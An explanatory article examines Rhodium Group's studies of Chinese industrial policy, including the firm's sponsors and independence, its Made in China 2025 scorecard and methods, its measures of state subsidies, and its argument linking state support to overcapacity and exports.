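# Rhodium Group's analysis of Chinese technology industrial policy, subsidies and overcapacity

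## Rhodium Group and the Chinese policies it studies

Rhodium Group is a private research firm with offices in New York, California, Washington and Paris. It studies China's economy and, in a separate practice, energy and climate. Since 2024 its China team has published a series of studies on Chinese industrial policy, meaning government intervention to shift production toward chosen sectors. Its analysts try to measure how much help the Chinese state gives its manufacturers, what that help has achieved, and how it affects competitors abroad. Much of this work traces back to Made in China 2025 (MIC25), a plan the Chinese government issued in 2015 to build up ten advanced manufacturing sectors and reduce the country's reliance on foreign technology. Officials stopped using the name within about four years but kept pursuing the plan's aims.

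### The firm and its people

Rhodium Group's partners own the whole company, which sells research, data and advice. Its *About* page gives 2008 as the founding year and 70 as the number of researchers on staff, but *Introducing Our Newly Redesigned Site*, a notice about its website, dates its commercial services from 2003. Its clients are companies, investors, governments, philanthropies and other non-profits. Some commission studies, and others use the firm's data tools. Rhodium Group's *What We Do* describes one tool that screens Chinese issuers of securities for exposure to sanctions and for ties to the party-state or the military, and another that tracks individual Chinese investments abroad.

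Daniel Rosen, a co-founder, leads the work on China. Among the other partners, Agatha Kratz runs corporate advisory work, Logan Wright runs research on Chinese markets, and Thilo Hanemann runs the datasets. Rosen wrote the 2025 assessment of MIC25 with Camille Boullenois, an associate director, and Malcolm Black, a research analyst, both of the China Projects team. The work on chips and AI comes mainly from the corporate advisory team, where Ben Reynolds is a senior analyst and Reva Goujon is a director who also leads dealings with clients. The people who publish on the dangers of depending on Chinese suppliers therefore work on a team that companies pay for advice, even when a particular study has no sponsor.

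### The studies and who paid for them

Six publications carry most of the analysis:

- Rhodium Group's *Overcapacity at the Gate*, a note of March 2024, argues that Chinese policy favors producers over households and so pushes output beyond what the home market can absorb. It names no sponsor.
- Goujon, Kleinhans and Gormley (2024), in *Thin Ice*, examined China's growing capacity in older-generation chips and the legal tools with which Washington could restrict them. The cover, dated May 2024, carries no client's name.
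- Rhodium Group's *Far From Normal* catalogs the ways in which the Chinese state helps firms, including many that trade law does not treat as subsidies. The firm paid for this paper itself and began it on its own initiative.
- Boullenois, Black and Rosen (2025), in *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, assessed the plan sector by sector in its final year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a lobby for American business, commissioned the study, which appeared in May 2025.
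- Rhodium Group's *China’s Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, of May 2026, follows the policy past the end of the plan, into older industries, services and new technologies. The Chamber wrote its preface.
- Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, compared China with the US and its partners across eight layers of technology, from raw materials to applications. They call the work, published in August 2026, nonpartisan and independent, and their acknowledgments mention no sponsor.

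In September 2026, Rhodium Group published *The Banks Behind the China Shock*, in which Boullenois and three colleagues describe how Beijing steers bank lending. Jeremy Smith's *Global Impacts of China’s Chemicals Buildout* followed in November. The firm's newest publication, *Recursive Self-Denial*, came out on December 2. In it, Goujon and Reynolds work through scenarios for US controls on chips and computing power.

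The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's role in the 2026 report is slightly less clear than its role in the 2025 study. The Chamber's preface, also published on its website as *China's Next Generation Industrial Policy* (2026), describes the 2025 study as commissioned by the Chamber and prepared independently, but doesn't describe the new report in either way. The Chamber presents the new report as its own contribution to the debate, so it probably commissioned this one too.

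In *Our Principles of Independence*, Rhodium Group says that it keeps final editorial control over every project, that its client contracts acknowledge this, and that it discloses the sponsor of any public research with commercial funding. If the firm follows this disclosure rule, no company or business lobby paid for *Overcapacity at the Gate*. The rule covers only commercial funding, however, so a foundation grant could in principle go undisclosed.

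Editorial control stops a client from rewriting the conclusions, but a client can still influence a study by choosing the question and supplying the survey respondents. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce did some of both. Boullenois and colleagues set out to build on the Chamber's own critical report on MIC25, published in 2017, and took from it their account of the plan's main instruments. They also surveyed Chamber members who operate in China. One question listed 17 items, from cheap credit to theft of intellectual property, and asked how far each had helped "your Chinese competitors" gain market share. The answers are informed, but managers who lose business to a rival have some reason to credit the rival's government. The Chamber did not approach the subject with an open mind either. In presenting the study, its *Was MIC25 Successful?* (2025) attributes to the plan a clear intent to advantage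 Chinese companies over foreign ones.

Several findings nonetheless run against the Chamber's likely interests. Because it had warned against the plan early, the Chamber had most to gain from a finding that subsidies had made Chinese firms dominant. Boullenois and colleagues found that Chinese firms still trail foreign ones in most of the plan's sectors, and that direct grants did not visibly shift toward those sectors. They also found that foreign companies did much to lower China's imports by moving production there, which is unflattering to the Chamber's members. These findings make crude bias unlikely, since an author writing to please the client would have softened or dropped them, but they cannot rule out bias in the choice of what to examine.

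The Chamber describes China's results in stronger terms than the study does. In its 2026 preface, the Chamber wrote that outcomes had tracked China's ambitions "to a striking degree" and that its own early warnings had been, if anything, measured. Boullenois and colleagues wrote that China had made substantial progress but that continuing dependencies had limited it. The preface does list the main gaps, but the study is a better source for Rhodium's verdict.

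The firm also says it does no lobbying or advocacy, but its analysts do take positions on policy. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon and colleagues recommend that the US and its partners form a coalition to pool demand and build supply chains outside China, which many governments would contest.

### How the Chinese state supports firms

Boullenois and colleagues separate industrial policy from "horizontal" measures, which help the whole economy. Training more engineers for every employer is a horizontal measure, while paying battery makers to expand is industrial policy because it favors one sector. They define state support broadly, as every advantage that a government gives firms, including subsidies, restrictions on foreign competitors, and the help that favored firms can get from officials.

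The most familiar form is the grant, which a firm need not repay. Tax breaks are less visible. Under China's "super deduction", a company that spends 100 yuan on research may subtract 200 from its taxable income. At the standard corporate tax rate of 25%, it saves 25 yuan more than it would with an ordinary deduction. The super deduction doesn't fit neatly into the definition of industrial policy, because any company outside a list of excluded sectors may use it. It did favor manufacturers for a time, since they got the full deduction in 2021, before other firms.

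Support through credit is harder to see. The state holds a majority in China's six largest commercial banks, and Chinese law requires commercial banks to lend under the guidance of the state's industrial policies. The central bank also provides cheap funds to banks on condition that they lend the money to designated sectors or borrowers. In *The Banks Behind the China Shock*, Boullenois and her co-authors also describe implicit guarantees, which influence lending without any instruction. A bank that expects the government to rescue a favored borrower will treat the loan as safe, whatever the borrower earns, and a bank that expects to be rescued itself has less reason to avoid bad loans. Economists call the result a soft budget constraint, meaning that the borrower can keep investing through losses that would close a firm elsewhere.

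Governments also provide firms with inputs below market price. Industrial land is systematically cheap in China, and local governments build factory buildings in industrial parks and offer them at a discount. But Rhodium Group found no evidence in *Far From Normal* that China subsidizes energy more widely than other countries do.

A protected home market also benefits Chinese companies financially, even though the government pays them nothing. Public buyers may prefer Chinese products, and regulators may admit a foreign company only if it forms a joint venture, shares technology or moves production to China. These measures largely escape the World Trade Organization's subsidy rules, which cover only financial contributions that benefit the recipient and come from a government, a public body or a private body acting on their orders. Other countries can impose duties against such a contribution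 only if it goes to particular firms or industries and does harm. A foreign company shut out of a Chinese hospital tender is harmed by state support, but there is no payment to challenge under these rules.

The state can also become a shareholder through government guidance funds. Central and local governments set up these funds, which invest public money and capital from other public and private investors in companies in priority industries. Unlike a grant, the investment can return a profit, but fund managers may accept a poorer return than a private fund would because guidance funds also serve a political purpose. China introduced the funds in 2005 and expanded them greatly after 2015. Provinces, cities and urban districts run their own, and Rhodium Group reported in 2026 that Beijing was consolidating them and tying them more closely to national goals.

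The best-known guidance fund is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, which is the national fund for semiconductors. The government has raised money for it in three phases, the third and largest in 2024, and added a separate fund for AI in January 2025.

### The Made in China 2025 plan

Most of these instruments existed before 2015, as did the wish for technological independence. China launched a high-technology program called 863 in 1986, a fifteen-year science plan with 16 "megaprojects" in 2006, and a program for strategic emerging industries in 2010. Beijing had also given foreign companies access to its market in exchange for technology. When it planned its high-speed railways in 2004, it invited Kawasaki, Bombardier, Alstom and Siemens to bid, but required them to work with Chinese manufacturers. By 2009 domestic manufacturers held about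 85% of the Chinese market for high-speed trains.

But China still bought most of its advanced medical scanners from foreign makers and had no large airliner of its own. MIC25 described Chinese manufacturing as large but not strong, and dependent on other countries for key technologies and high-end equipment. It set out a ten-year plan for ten sectors, which Boullenois and colleagues list with their subdivisions.

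| Sector | What it includes |
|---|---|
| New-generation information technology | Chips, communication equipment, operating systems and industrial software |
| High-end machine tools and robots | Computer-controlled machine tools, robots |
| Aerospace equipment | Aircraft, engines, on-board systems |
| Marine engineering and high-tech ships | Offshore equipment, advanced vessels |
| Advanced rail equipment | Rail transit equipment |
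| Energy-saving and new energy vehicles | Fuel-efficient, electric and connected cars |
| Electric power equipment | Generation, transmission and transformers |
| New materials | Basic, strategic and cutting-edge materials |
| Biomedicine and medical devices | Drugs, high-performance devices |
| Agricultural equipment | Farm machinery |

The plan was a broad strategy, and a technical roadmap known as the "Green Book" set numerical targets for each product's market share and localization. Localization means making a product inside China, whether the maker is Chinese or foreign. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology maintained that the roadmap was a scientific document, not policy, but most observers read it as political guidance backed by the top leadership. The Chamber identified and translated the roadmap in late 2015 and shared the translation with companies, governments and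 research institutes. Ministries and local governments then wrote their own rules to carry out the plan, and by the end of 2018 there were 445 national policy documents.

The best-known target was 70% self-sufficiency in core basic components and key basic materials by 2025. Self-sufficiency means meeting Chinese demand without foreign supply, but the Green Book measured it in several ways. Some targets were for the share of the Chinese market held by goods made in China, which a foreign company's Chinese factory could help to meet. Others were for goods that Chinese firms had designed and produced, or for parts that were both made in China and under Chinese control. One executive told Rhodium's researchers that officials had "quietly" let companies know that any production in China could count. Interviews suggested that this tolerance often faded once local firms were strong enough to compete.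 The 70% figure therefore covers two rather different aims, one that leaves room for foreign manufacturers in China and one that would eventually replace them.

The explicit market-share targets in Made in China 2025 (MIC25) alarmed foreign governments. In 2018 the Trump administration concluded an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the US to answer unfair foreign practices with tariffs. The administration called Chinese trade policies, including MIC25, "unreasonable and discriminatory". It then imposed tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods, explicitly targeting industries including some from the plan, and tightened export controls and screening of foreign investment. The Biden administration largely continued these policies.

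Beijing responded by playing the plan down. Chinese media covered it less, and by 2019 it had vanished from policy lists and major speeches, which led some observers to think the government had abandoned it. Its aims reappeared under other labels, such as "high-quality growth" and "dual circulation". In a 2020 speech published in the party journal *Qiushi*, Xi Jinping called for an independent and controllable domestic production system that could sustain the economy in extreme circumstances. The 2018 update of the Green Book put more weight on self-reliance, and the 2023 update added older industries such as textiles and household appliances. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, industrial machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, most of which were already in the 2015 plan.

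## Rhodium's assessment of Made in China 2025

Boullenois and colleagues concluded that China had reached many, but not all, of the plan's goals. They first had to define success, because the plan had several aims and progress on one did not guarantee progress on another.

### Four tests of success

Most earlier evaluations had settled on a single criterion, such as research output or the number of official targets met. Boullenois and colleagues instead put each sector through four tests:

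- Import dependence concerns where goods come from. The evidence is trade data, along with Chinese industry reports on particular products.
- Dependence on foreign firms concerns who makes the goods, wherever the factory is. The main evidence is Chinese companies' share of their home market.
- Global competitiveness concerns sales abroad. The indicators are companies' shares of the world market and the number of Chinese firms in the global top ten by revenue.
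- Technological leadership concerns how close Chinese firms are to the best in the world. The indicators are China's share of international patents and the opinions of people in the industry.

An appendix gives the rules for turning this evidence into ratings.

| Test | Strong | Mixed | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import dependence | Imports are more than twice exports in under 10% of product categories | 10% to 30% of categories | Over 30% of categories |
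| Dependence on foreign firms | China is fully self-sufficient | Dependent for some important high-tech inputs | Dependent for most high-tech inputs |
| Technological leadership | Chinese firms lead in many cutting-edge technologies | Behind in some, level in others | Behind in all or most |
| Global competitiveness | Over 20% of world exports, and a Chinese firm in the global top ten | Anything in between | Under 10% of world exports, and a share above 30% in fewer than 10% of product categories |

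Another researcher could check the ratings for import dependence and competitiveness, because their rules have numerical cut-offs. The other two ratings depend on judgment. Patents are one indicator of technological leadership, but the rating rule sets no threshold for them and relies on interviews and industry reports.

A sector in the Green Book can contain thousands of products, so the researchers sampled at least two or three for each subdivision, covering both simple and advanced goods. Each product had to meet at least two of four conditions: a numerical target in the plan, available data, relevance to security or to US-China competition in technology, and importance within Chinese industry. The sample isn't random, and the security condition probably biases it toward advanced goods in which China is weak.

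Interviews and a survey of U.S. Chamber of Commerce members supplement the data, but Boullenois and colleagues do not report how many companies answered the survey. Nine makers of advanced medical devices took part, and the chart of chip companies' answers appears to cover six at most. One prominent finding is that 62% of foreign firms expected their Chinese competitors to catch up technologically within five to ten years. Without the total number of respondents, it is hard to judge how reliable that percentage is.

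### Imports and foreign firms: the case of CT scanners

Computed tomography (CT) scanners, which use X-rays to build cross-sectional images of the body, show why the researchers assess imports and foreign firms' market share separately. In 2022 foreign firms held roughly 80% of the Chinese market, but imports met only about 40% of demand. If all the imported scanners came from foreign firms, those firms made about half of the scanners they sold in China at factories there. Those scanners would count toward a target for goods made in China but not toward one for Chinese firms' market share.

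Government purchasing helps explain this pattern. Public hospitals reportedly provide 85% of medical care in China. In a 2021 notice, the government told them to buy a rising share of 315 types of medical and scientific device from producers in China. Over the next two years, imports of CT equipment fell 45% and those of ultrasound scanners fell 47%. Some of the drop may reflect the end of pandemic buying, since imports had peaked in 2021. Eight of the nine device makers in the survey had expanded production in China over the previous decade. Their leading reason was growth in Chinese demand, with localization requirements and import barriers tied for second.

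Meanwhile, China imported more X-ray tubes, a component of CT scanners. Part of the apparent fall in dependence may therefore be a switch from importing scanners to importing their parts.

### How the study measures import dependence

Data on the share of Chinese demand met by imports are often missing, so Boullenois and colleagues use a proxy. For each sector, they calculate the share of six-digit customs codes, each covering a category of goods, in which China imports at least twice as much as it exports. If 15 of a sector's 50 codes met that threshold, the sector would score 30%. They reason that a country that exports as much as China would normally sell abroad whatever it makes well, so a large excess of imports suggests that domestic producers lag.

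By this measure, dependence in advanced electronics fell from 30% of product codes in 2015 to 22% in 2023, and it almost disappeared in rail and power generation. But it fell only from 39% to 38% in biotech and medical devices, and from 41% to 40% in aerospace. Boullenois and colleagues write that every sector in the plan saw "substantial reductions" in import dependence, which overstates the declines in the last two sectors.

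The proxy is crude because it gives a code with little trade the same weight as one worth billions of dollars, and it registers a change only when a product crosses the two-to-one line. It also does not separate cheap versions of a product from advanced ones. In 2020, for example, China's imported oscillators cost over 10,000 yuan each, while its exported ones cost about 1,800. Large exports of cheap models in a category like this can hide dependence on imports of expensive ones.

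The proxy can also make China look more dependent than it is. Imports of selected medical devices fell from 24% of the Chinese market in 2015 to 14% in 2023, a much larger improvement than the proxy shows. The two measures cover different goods, since the proxy includes biotech, but the gap between their results suggests that the proxy missed much of the shift to local production.

Industrial upgrading can raise imports, because more advanced factories need more advanced equipment. China's high-tech exports grew from about $650 billion in 2015 to $850 billion in 2023, and its high-tech imports grew from $550 billion to $690 billion.

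### The scorecard

The ratings describe each sector as of 2023.

| Sector | Import dependence | Dependence on foreign firms | Technological leadership | Global competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Power generation and transmission | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Farm machinery | Strong | Strong | Mixed | Mixed |
| Ships and offshore equipment | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Strong |
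| Information technology | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Fuel-efficient and electric vehicles | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Robots and machine tools | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Weak |
| New materials | Not rated | Weak | Weak | Mixed |
| Aerospace | Weak | Weak | Weak | Mixed |
| Biomedicine and medical devices | Weak | Weak | Mixed | Mixed |

Half of the 40 cells are rated "mixed", often because a sector contains both a success and a failure. Vehicles are the clearest case. Electric and plug-in hybrid cars grew from 3% of the Chinese car market in 2015 to 40% in August 2024, and by early 2024 Chinese companies had 58% of world sales of electric vehicles. But foreign firms still held around 60% of the Chinese market for cars with combustion engines. Chinese suppliers of car antennas dominate at home but have hardly begun to sell abroad, while multinationals still dominate anti-lock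 brakes. A reader can learn very little about electric cars from a single rating for the whole sector. Information technology has the same problem, since it combines telecommunications equipment, where China leads, with chips and operating systems, where it depends heavily on others.

China has under 5% of world aerospace exports, yet the sector rates "mixed" on competitiveness. Drones probably raise the sector's average, because the rule counts product categories and China leads in every category of unmanned aircraft.

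The competitiveness rating also blurs Chinese production with Chinese ownership. It relies on China's share of world exports, but foreign companies account for 28% of China's exports. The requirement for a Chinese firm in the global top ten only partly corrects for this, because China can also meet it through an acquisition. In robotics, China's standing in the top ten changed only because the appliance maker Midea bought the German manufacturer KUKA in 2016.

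### Targets met and missed

Besides rating sectors, Boullenois and colleagues checked the Green Book's market-share targets. A tally of their verdicts shows how much the result depends on the kind of target, though it is approximate because some entries combine several numbers.

| What the target measured | Met | Partly met | Missed | Not assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Chinese market for goods made in China | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
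| Share of Chinese market for Chinese firms | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Share of world market for Chinese firms | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

China met most of the targets that foreign companies' factories in China could help meet, but only two of the 12 assessed targets for Chinese firms in the domestic market. It did better on targets for global market share, but the plan set these only for telecommunications equipment, ships and aerospace, and China was already a major producer of the first two.

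Telecommunications was a clear success, as Chinese firms passed the target of 35% of the world market for mobile network equipment. In high-end machine tools, the plan called for Chinese firms to hold 70% of the home market by 2020 and 80% by 2025, but they had about 15%. Chinese airliners were supposed to take 5% of the home market by 2020, but the C919, the country's first large airliner, didn't make its first commercial flight until 2023. At the time of the study, its maker had built only 16.

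Missing a target does not always mean a policy failed. Made in China 2025 set a target for Chinese brands to hold 40% of the market for fuel-efficient vehicles by 2020. China missed it, but by then officials had largely lost interest in these vehicles. A 2012 government plan had covered both fuel-efficient and electric vehicles, but its 2020 successor was devoted to electric vehicles and barely mentioned fuel-efficient ones.

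Boullenois and colleagues are generous in marking some targets as fully achieved. One is the agricultural machinery target, although they put domestic supply at around 90% of demand in 2023, which meets the original 90% target but not the 95% due by 2025. Another is the target for Chinese electric-vehicle brands to hold 70% of the home market by 2020 and 80% by 2025. A note puts their share at about 80% in 2022, but the main text gives Chinese companies almost 52% of the electric-vehicle market in 2023. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of the market, but on the lower one China would have missed the target.

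### How much did the plan cause?

The scorecard is good evidence of Chinese industrial strength but poor evidence that the plan worked, because it rates each industry's position in 2023 rather than its progress since 2015. Rail and power equipment, the only sectors with top marks throughout, were already strong when the plan began. Boullenois and colleagues write that power generation improved only a little during the decade because China had achieved basic self-sufficiency by 2015.

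Boullenois and colleagues do not estimate what would have happened without the plan, so they cannot isolate its effect. The closest they come is a comparison of exports. Between 2015 and 2023, China's share of world exports grew faster in most of the plan's sectors than in sectors outside it. The share rose from 28% to 40% in power generation and transmission equipment, and from 3% to 9% in vehicles. But governments tend to pick sectors they expect to grow, so some difference would be likely even if the plan had achieved nothing.

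US subsidiaries in China grew more slowly after the plan began in 2015 than before, which is some evidence against the claim that it drove foreign firms to localize. Their research spending rose by 77% and their value added by 43% between 2015 and 2023, compared with 105% and 156% in the preceding seven years. But the Chinese economy was also growing faster in the earlier period, so the slowdown doesn't show that the plan had no effect. The share of foreign investment going to the plan's high-tech sectors nearly doubled within a few years of 2015, though those data end in 2019.

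Boullenois and colleagues concede that the plan's role in localization is "not entirely certain" and mention Chinese demand, skilled workers and stronger local competitors as other motives. Their executive summary makes a stronger claim, describing a surge in industrial and technological capability "tied directly to MIC25", but the evidence supports the more cautious wording.

Boullenois and colleagues found that Chinese firms gained most in world markets in industries that needed a lot of capital, had unusually large demand in China, or had no established foreign leader. Electric cars fit this description well, but industrial robots do not, because Japanese and European manufacturers were already established and the technology was hard to copy. China subsidized robot buyers more heavily than any other country did, according to a 2019 report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation,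 an American think tank. Yet in 2023 the combined revenue of six leading Chinese manufacturers was only 15% of that of ABB, one of the established leaders. State support probably helped in both industries, but it was not enough by itself to produce a world leader.

Much of the study's data stops in 2022 or 2023, and some is older. In 2021 Chinese firms had 18% of the home market for heavy six-axis robots and 34% for light ones, both below the target of 50% by 2020. By 2024 they were reportedly selling more robots in China than foreign firms were. Chinese companies were involved in under 5% of large pharmaceutical deals in 2020 and nearly 30% in 2024. Boullenois and colleagues call their assessment conservative because of the age of the data. The study therefore probably understates what Chinese industry can now do, though it may attribute too much of that to the plan.

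### Other evaluations of the plan

The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, was much more positive in 2024. Boullenois and colleagues report that it found China had met over 86% of 260 targets. In their own tables, China fully met 11 of the 27 targets they could assess, or 18 if partial successes count. The newspaper used a different list, which appears to have included technical milestones as well as market shares, since the missed targets included advanced lithography, a process for printing circuits on chips, and intercontinental aircraft. Developing a product is easier than winning most of a market with it. Any such percentage also gives minor and major targets equal weight.

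Bloomberg judged the plan largely a success in 2024, after tracking 13 critical technologies. It found that China led the world in five and was catching up quickly in seven. Bloomberg's analysis measures technological standing and, like Rhodium's scorecard, doesn't separate the plan's effect from other causes.

The most direct challenge to the plan's success is a 2024 firm-level study published by the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a network of economists based in Europe. Boullenois and colleagues summarize it as finding that the plan channeled subsidies into research at the targeted firms, but that those firms did not become much more productive or profitable. Rhodium's findings are compatible with this, since none of its four tests measures whether a company makes money or uses its resources well. A subsidized firm can take market share from a foreign rival while losing money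 on every sale. A government might accept that result if it cares mainly about security, but would have reason to be disappointed if it wanted faster growth.

The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China published a review of the plan in April 2025. It surveyed companies with much the same interests as the U.S. Chamber's members, so it is not an independent check on any bias they share, but its results help interpret the scorecard's weak ratings. On average across the plan's sectors, 29% of foreign firms faced Chinese competitors offering equal or better products at similar or lower prices, rising to 44% in telecommunications equipment. The share of firms reporting that no Chinese competitor was close to replacing their products was highest in aerospace, biopharmaceuticals and medical devices, at only 7%. Chinese firms can evidently be close enough to worry a foreign company while China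 still depends on foreign suppliers for its best equipment.

### From ten sectors to an "industrial policy of everything"

In its May 2026 follow-up, Rhodium Group says the policy has outgrown the original plan and calls the result an "industrial policy of everything". The 2023 Green Book dropped ships from the original ten sectors and added seven others, including food production, construction materials and measurement devices, for a total of 16. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 added nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and embodied intelligence (AI that operates in robots and other physical machines).

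The policy also extends further into the components, materials and machines that other industries need. An official catalog of these inputs grew from 682 items in 11 sectors in 2016 to 1,047 items in 21 sectors by 2021, with industrial software among the additions.

Industries rarely lose support once they succeed. Rail equipment no longer appears in Rhodium's list of the Five-Year Plan's priority sectors, yet CRRC, the state-owned train maker, is still the seventh-largest recipient of direct subsidies among listed companies. In batteries and solar power, where Chinese firms already lead, planners now target "new types of batteries" and "new solar cells". Meanwhile, the number of products for which China supplies more than half of world exports rose from 192 in 2021 to 315 in 2024.

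According to Rhodium Group, Chinese leaders regard their earlier policies as largely successful and believe they can extend them to new industries. The 2025 study's findings only partly support this view. Chinese firms did best in industries with particular advantages, which many of the newly added sectors may lack. Rhodium Group also warns that a longer list of priorities could spread capital thinly and leave local governments and banks unsure which sectors matter most.

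## How Rhodium measures state support and links it to overcapacity

Rhodium Group's analysts argue that state support for Chinese industry grew after 2015 and that it helps explain why China now makes more than it can sell at home. Rhodium's *Far From Normal* measures this support channel by channel and gives no overall total of its own. Some of its figures are Rhodium's, and others come from Chinese officials, the OECD (an organization of mostly rich countries) or the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The table combines these figures with others from Boullenois and colleagues.

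| Channel | Finding | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Average per listed firm up 80%, 2015–2023 | Rhodium, from company accounts |
| Tax breaks for innovation | Up 28.8% a year, 2018–2022 | Chinese tax authority |
| Guidance funds | Investment up more than fivefold, 2015–2020 | Rhodium's own database |
| Cheap industrial land | RMB 206 billion in 2019, or 0.21% of GDP | CSIS |
| Industrial parks | RMB 362 billion in eight provinces in 2024, perhaps RMB 1 trillion nationally | Rhodium, extrapolating from bond data |
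| Grants, tax breaks, cheap finance and similar help | 4.5% of firms' revenue, against 0.69% in OECD countries | OECD |

### What the figures show

Grants are the weakest evidence of a surge in state support. They grew slightly more slowly than GDP, and firms outside the MIC25 sectors gained at least as much as firms inside them. Among MIC25 sectors, average grants grew faster than GDP only in power generation and information technology. The average grant fell in 2024 for the first time since at least 2016.

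Total grants, however, will rise faster than the average per firm if more companies list. Company accounts also leave out unlisted firms. The OECD found that some of these, including the maker of the C919 airliner, receive far more than most listed companies in their sectors. Most of the money comes from local governments and is hard to trace. Of the grants the train maker CRRC disclosed in 2022, 3% came from the central government, 3% from provinces and the rest from lower levels of government.

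Tax breaks grew much faster, nearly tripling in four years. *Far From Normal* gives the growth rate as 28.5%, citing the same official article as the MIC25 study. It also puts research tax incentives at RMB 1.3 billion in 2022, which is under $200 million for the whole country and almost certainly a unit error. Boullenois and colleagues describe the tax breaks as more closely tailored to MIC25 than the grants, but the largest tax break, the super deduction for research, is open to firms in most sectors.

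The fivefold rise in guidance fund investment is more striking, though not all of this money went to advanced manufacturing. According to Rhodium Group, infrastructure and transportation received the largest share. About 37,000 entities received money from the funds between 2008 and 2022, but half of the money went to 150 companies, only 20 of which were private.

The estimates of state support, 4.5% for Chinese firms and 0.69% for their OECD rivals, come from the OECD rather than Rhodium. *Far From Normal* attributes them to OECD research on firms in 13 sectors between 2005 and 2019, and its notes cite OECD papers from 2021 and 2023. More than half of the Chinese support was below-market borrowing. Boullenois and colleagues repeat the comparison without crediting the OECD, in a passage about how support intensified after MIC25. The estimates can't show that increase because they are averages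 over 15 years, ten of which came before the plan. They are good evidence that Chinese firms in those sectors received several times more help than their OECD rivals, but they don't cover the rest of the economy or the years since 2019.

### Support that a count of subsidies misses

*Far From Normal* argues that even a perfect count of subsidies would miss much of Chinese firms' advantage, because support is built into the economic system. For example, implicit guarantees of a government rescue let loss-making companies keep renewing their loans and selling below cost, even though the government pays them nothing. Rhodium Group offers indirect evidence that this is common. Banks reported a falling share of bad loans while the share of companies making losses rose, and state auditors found that 16 of 43 banks had twice the bad loans they had reported.

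Closed markets can have a similar effect. Between 2015 and 2019, carmakers qualified for electric-vehicle subsidies only if they bought batteries from an approved list of 57 Chinese manufacturers. The subsidy officially went to carmakers, but it also guaranteed customers for Chinese battery firms and shut out LG, Samsung and Panasonic. Support can also pass down a supply chain. Primary aluminum makes up 75% to 85% of the cost of semi-finished aluminum products, so support for a smelter lowers costs for the makers of aircraft, ships and trains.

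This broader view helps explain how Chinese industry could expand so quickly while grants lagged behind GDP. It also makes any total very hard to verify, because the researcher must estimate what each firm would have paid without help. For a loan, the researcher must estimate what a bank would charge if nobody expected a rescue, but expectations of rescue affect interest rates throughout China. The European Commission faced this problem in its 2024 investigation of Chinese electric cars and used benchmarks from elsewhere, including land prices in Taiwan, so the size of the subsidy it found depended on the benchmarks it chose. Adding up the channels can also count the same help twice, once as cheap electricity for a smelter and again as cheap aluminum for its customers.

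Rhodium Group is therefore right not to offer a total for state support. But its claim that China's systemic support exceeds that of any other large economy rests mainly on a judgment about institutions, such as state control of the banks, rather than measurement. With such a broad definition of support, Rhodium can also credit the state for almost any success after the fact, since a firm that thrives without grants may still have had easy credit or a protected market.

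### Tighter control from Beijing

By 2026, Beijing had less money to spend. In *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, Rhodium Group reports that government revenue fell to 15.4% of GDP in 2025, compared with an OECD average of about 34%. The central government responded by taking closer control of how the money was spent.

Local governments had set up thousands of guidance funds, many duplicating one another's investments. Fund managers faced strict audits and little tolerance for losses, so they often backed large, well-connected companies instead of risky young ones. New rules in 2025 specified where the funds may invest and introduced scores for how well they follow national policy. The rules also encouraged longer investments and more tolerance of early failures.

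Beijing also expanded its use of cheap central bank money to steer lending. The yearly quota for technology loans rose from RMB 200 billion in 2022 to RMB 1.2 trillion in January 2026. The new quota equals 0.4% of all outstanding loans but about 8% of new corporate lending. The quota is a ceiling, so the increase shows that Beijing wants more technology lending but doesn't show how much banks have lent.

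In private equity and venture capital, state money made up 81% of the capital that investors put into funds in 2025, up from 65% in 2019. The data come from Zero2IPO, a Chinese research firm, and include investments by state-owned companies. The state's share could have risen without the state investing more, because private investors pulled back and activity in these markets was well below its 2021 peak. Rhodium Group attributes part of the private retreat to competition from public money.

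### From state support to excess capacity

In *Overcapacity at the Gate*, Rhodium Group connects state support to foreign markets through a chain of five steps:

1. The government supports producers more than households. In 2020 it offered companies tax credits, production subsidies and lower interest rates, and it kept this emphasis when growth disappointed in 2023. After the property market slumped in 2021, banks also moved credit toward manufacturing.
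2. Household demand stays weak. Pandemic restrictions held back spending, and the property slump reduced demand for goods from furniture to machinery.
3. Firms survive without making a profit. Banks let struggling companies postpone repayments. Some companies even expanded, because they expected officials in any later consolidation to save the largest firms, not the most profitable.
4. Capacity utilization, meaning output as a share of what existing plants could produce, falls. Firms cut prices to find buyers for what they could make.
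5. Firms turn to foreign customers. China exported seven times as many electric vehicles in 2023 as in 2019, and five times as many solar cells as in 2018.

The third step is to separate structural overcapacity from cyclical overcapacity. In a normal downturn, demand falls and factories stand idle until demand recovers or losses force some to close. Overcapacity is structural when firms keep or expand unused capacity because they are under little pressure to make a profit.

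Utilization rates alone are not enough to distinguish the two. Makers of silicon wafers, the thin slices used in solar cells, ran at 78% of capacity in 2019 and 57% in 2022, a fall steep enough to suggest a serious problem. For Chinese industry as a whole, utilization dropped below 75% in early 2023 for the first time since 2016. It recovered to 75.9% by the end of the year, about the same as in 2018 and 2019. Healthy rates also vary by industry. A healthy rate is around 80% for a chip plant and between 70% and 80% for a car factory.

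Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, has found that capacity utilization is also low in the US and the EU. This is a good objection to treating China's overall rate as proof of structural overcapacity. It applies less to the rest of Rhodium's argument, which also relies on loss-making firms and on the gap between what China produces and what it consumes. A country could run its factories at full capacity and still export a large surplus.

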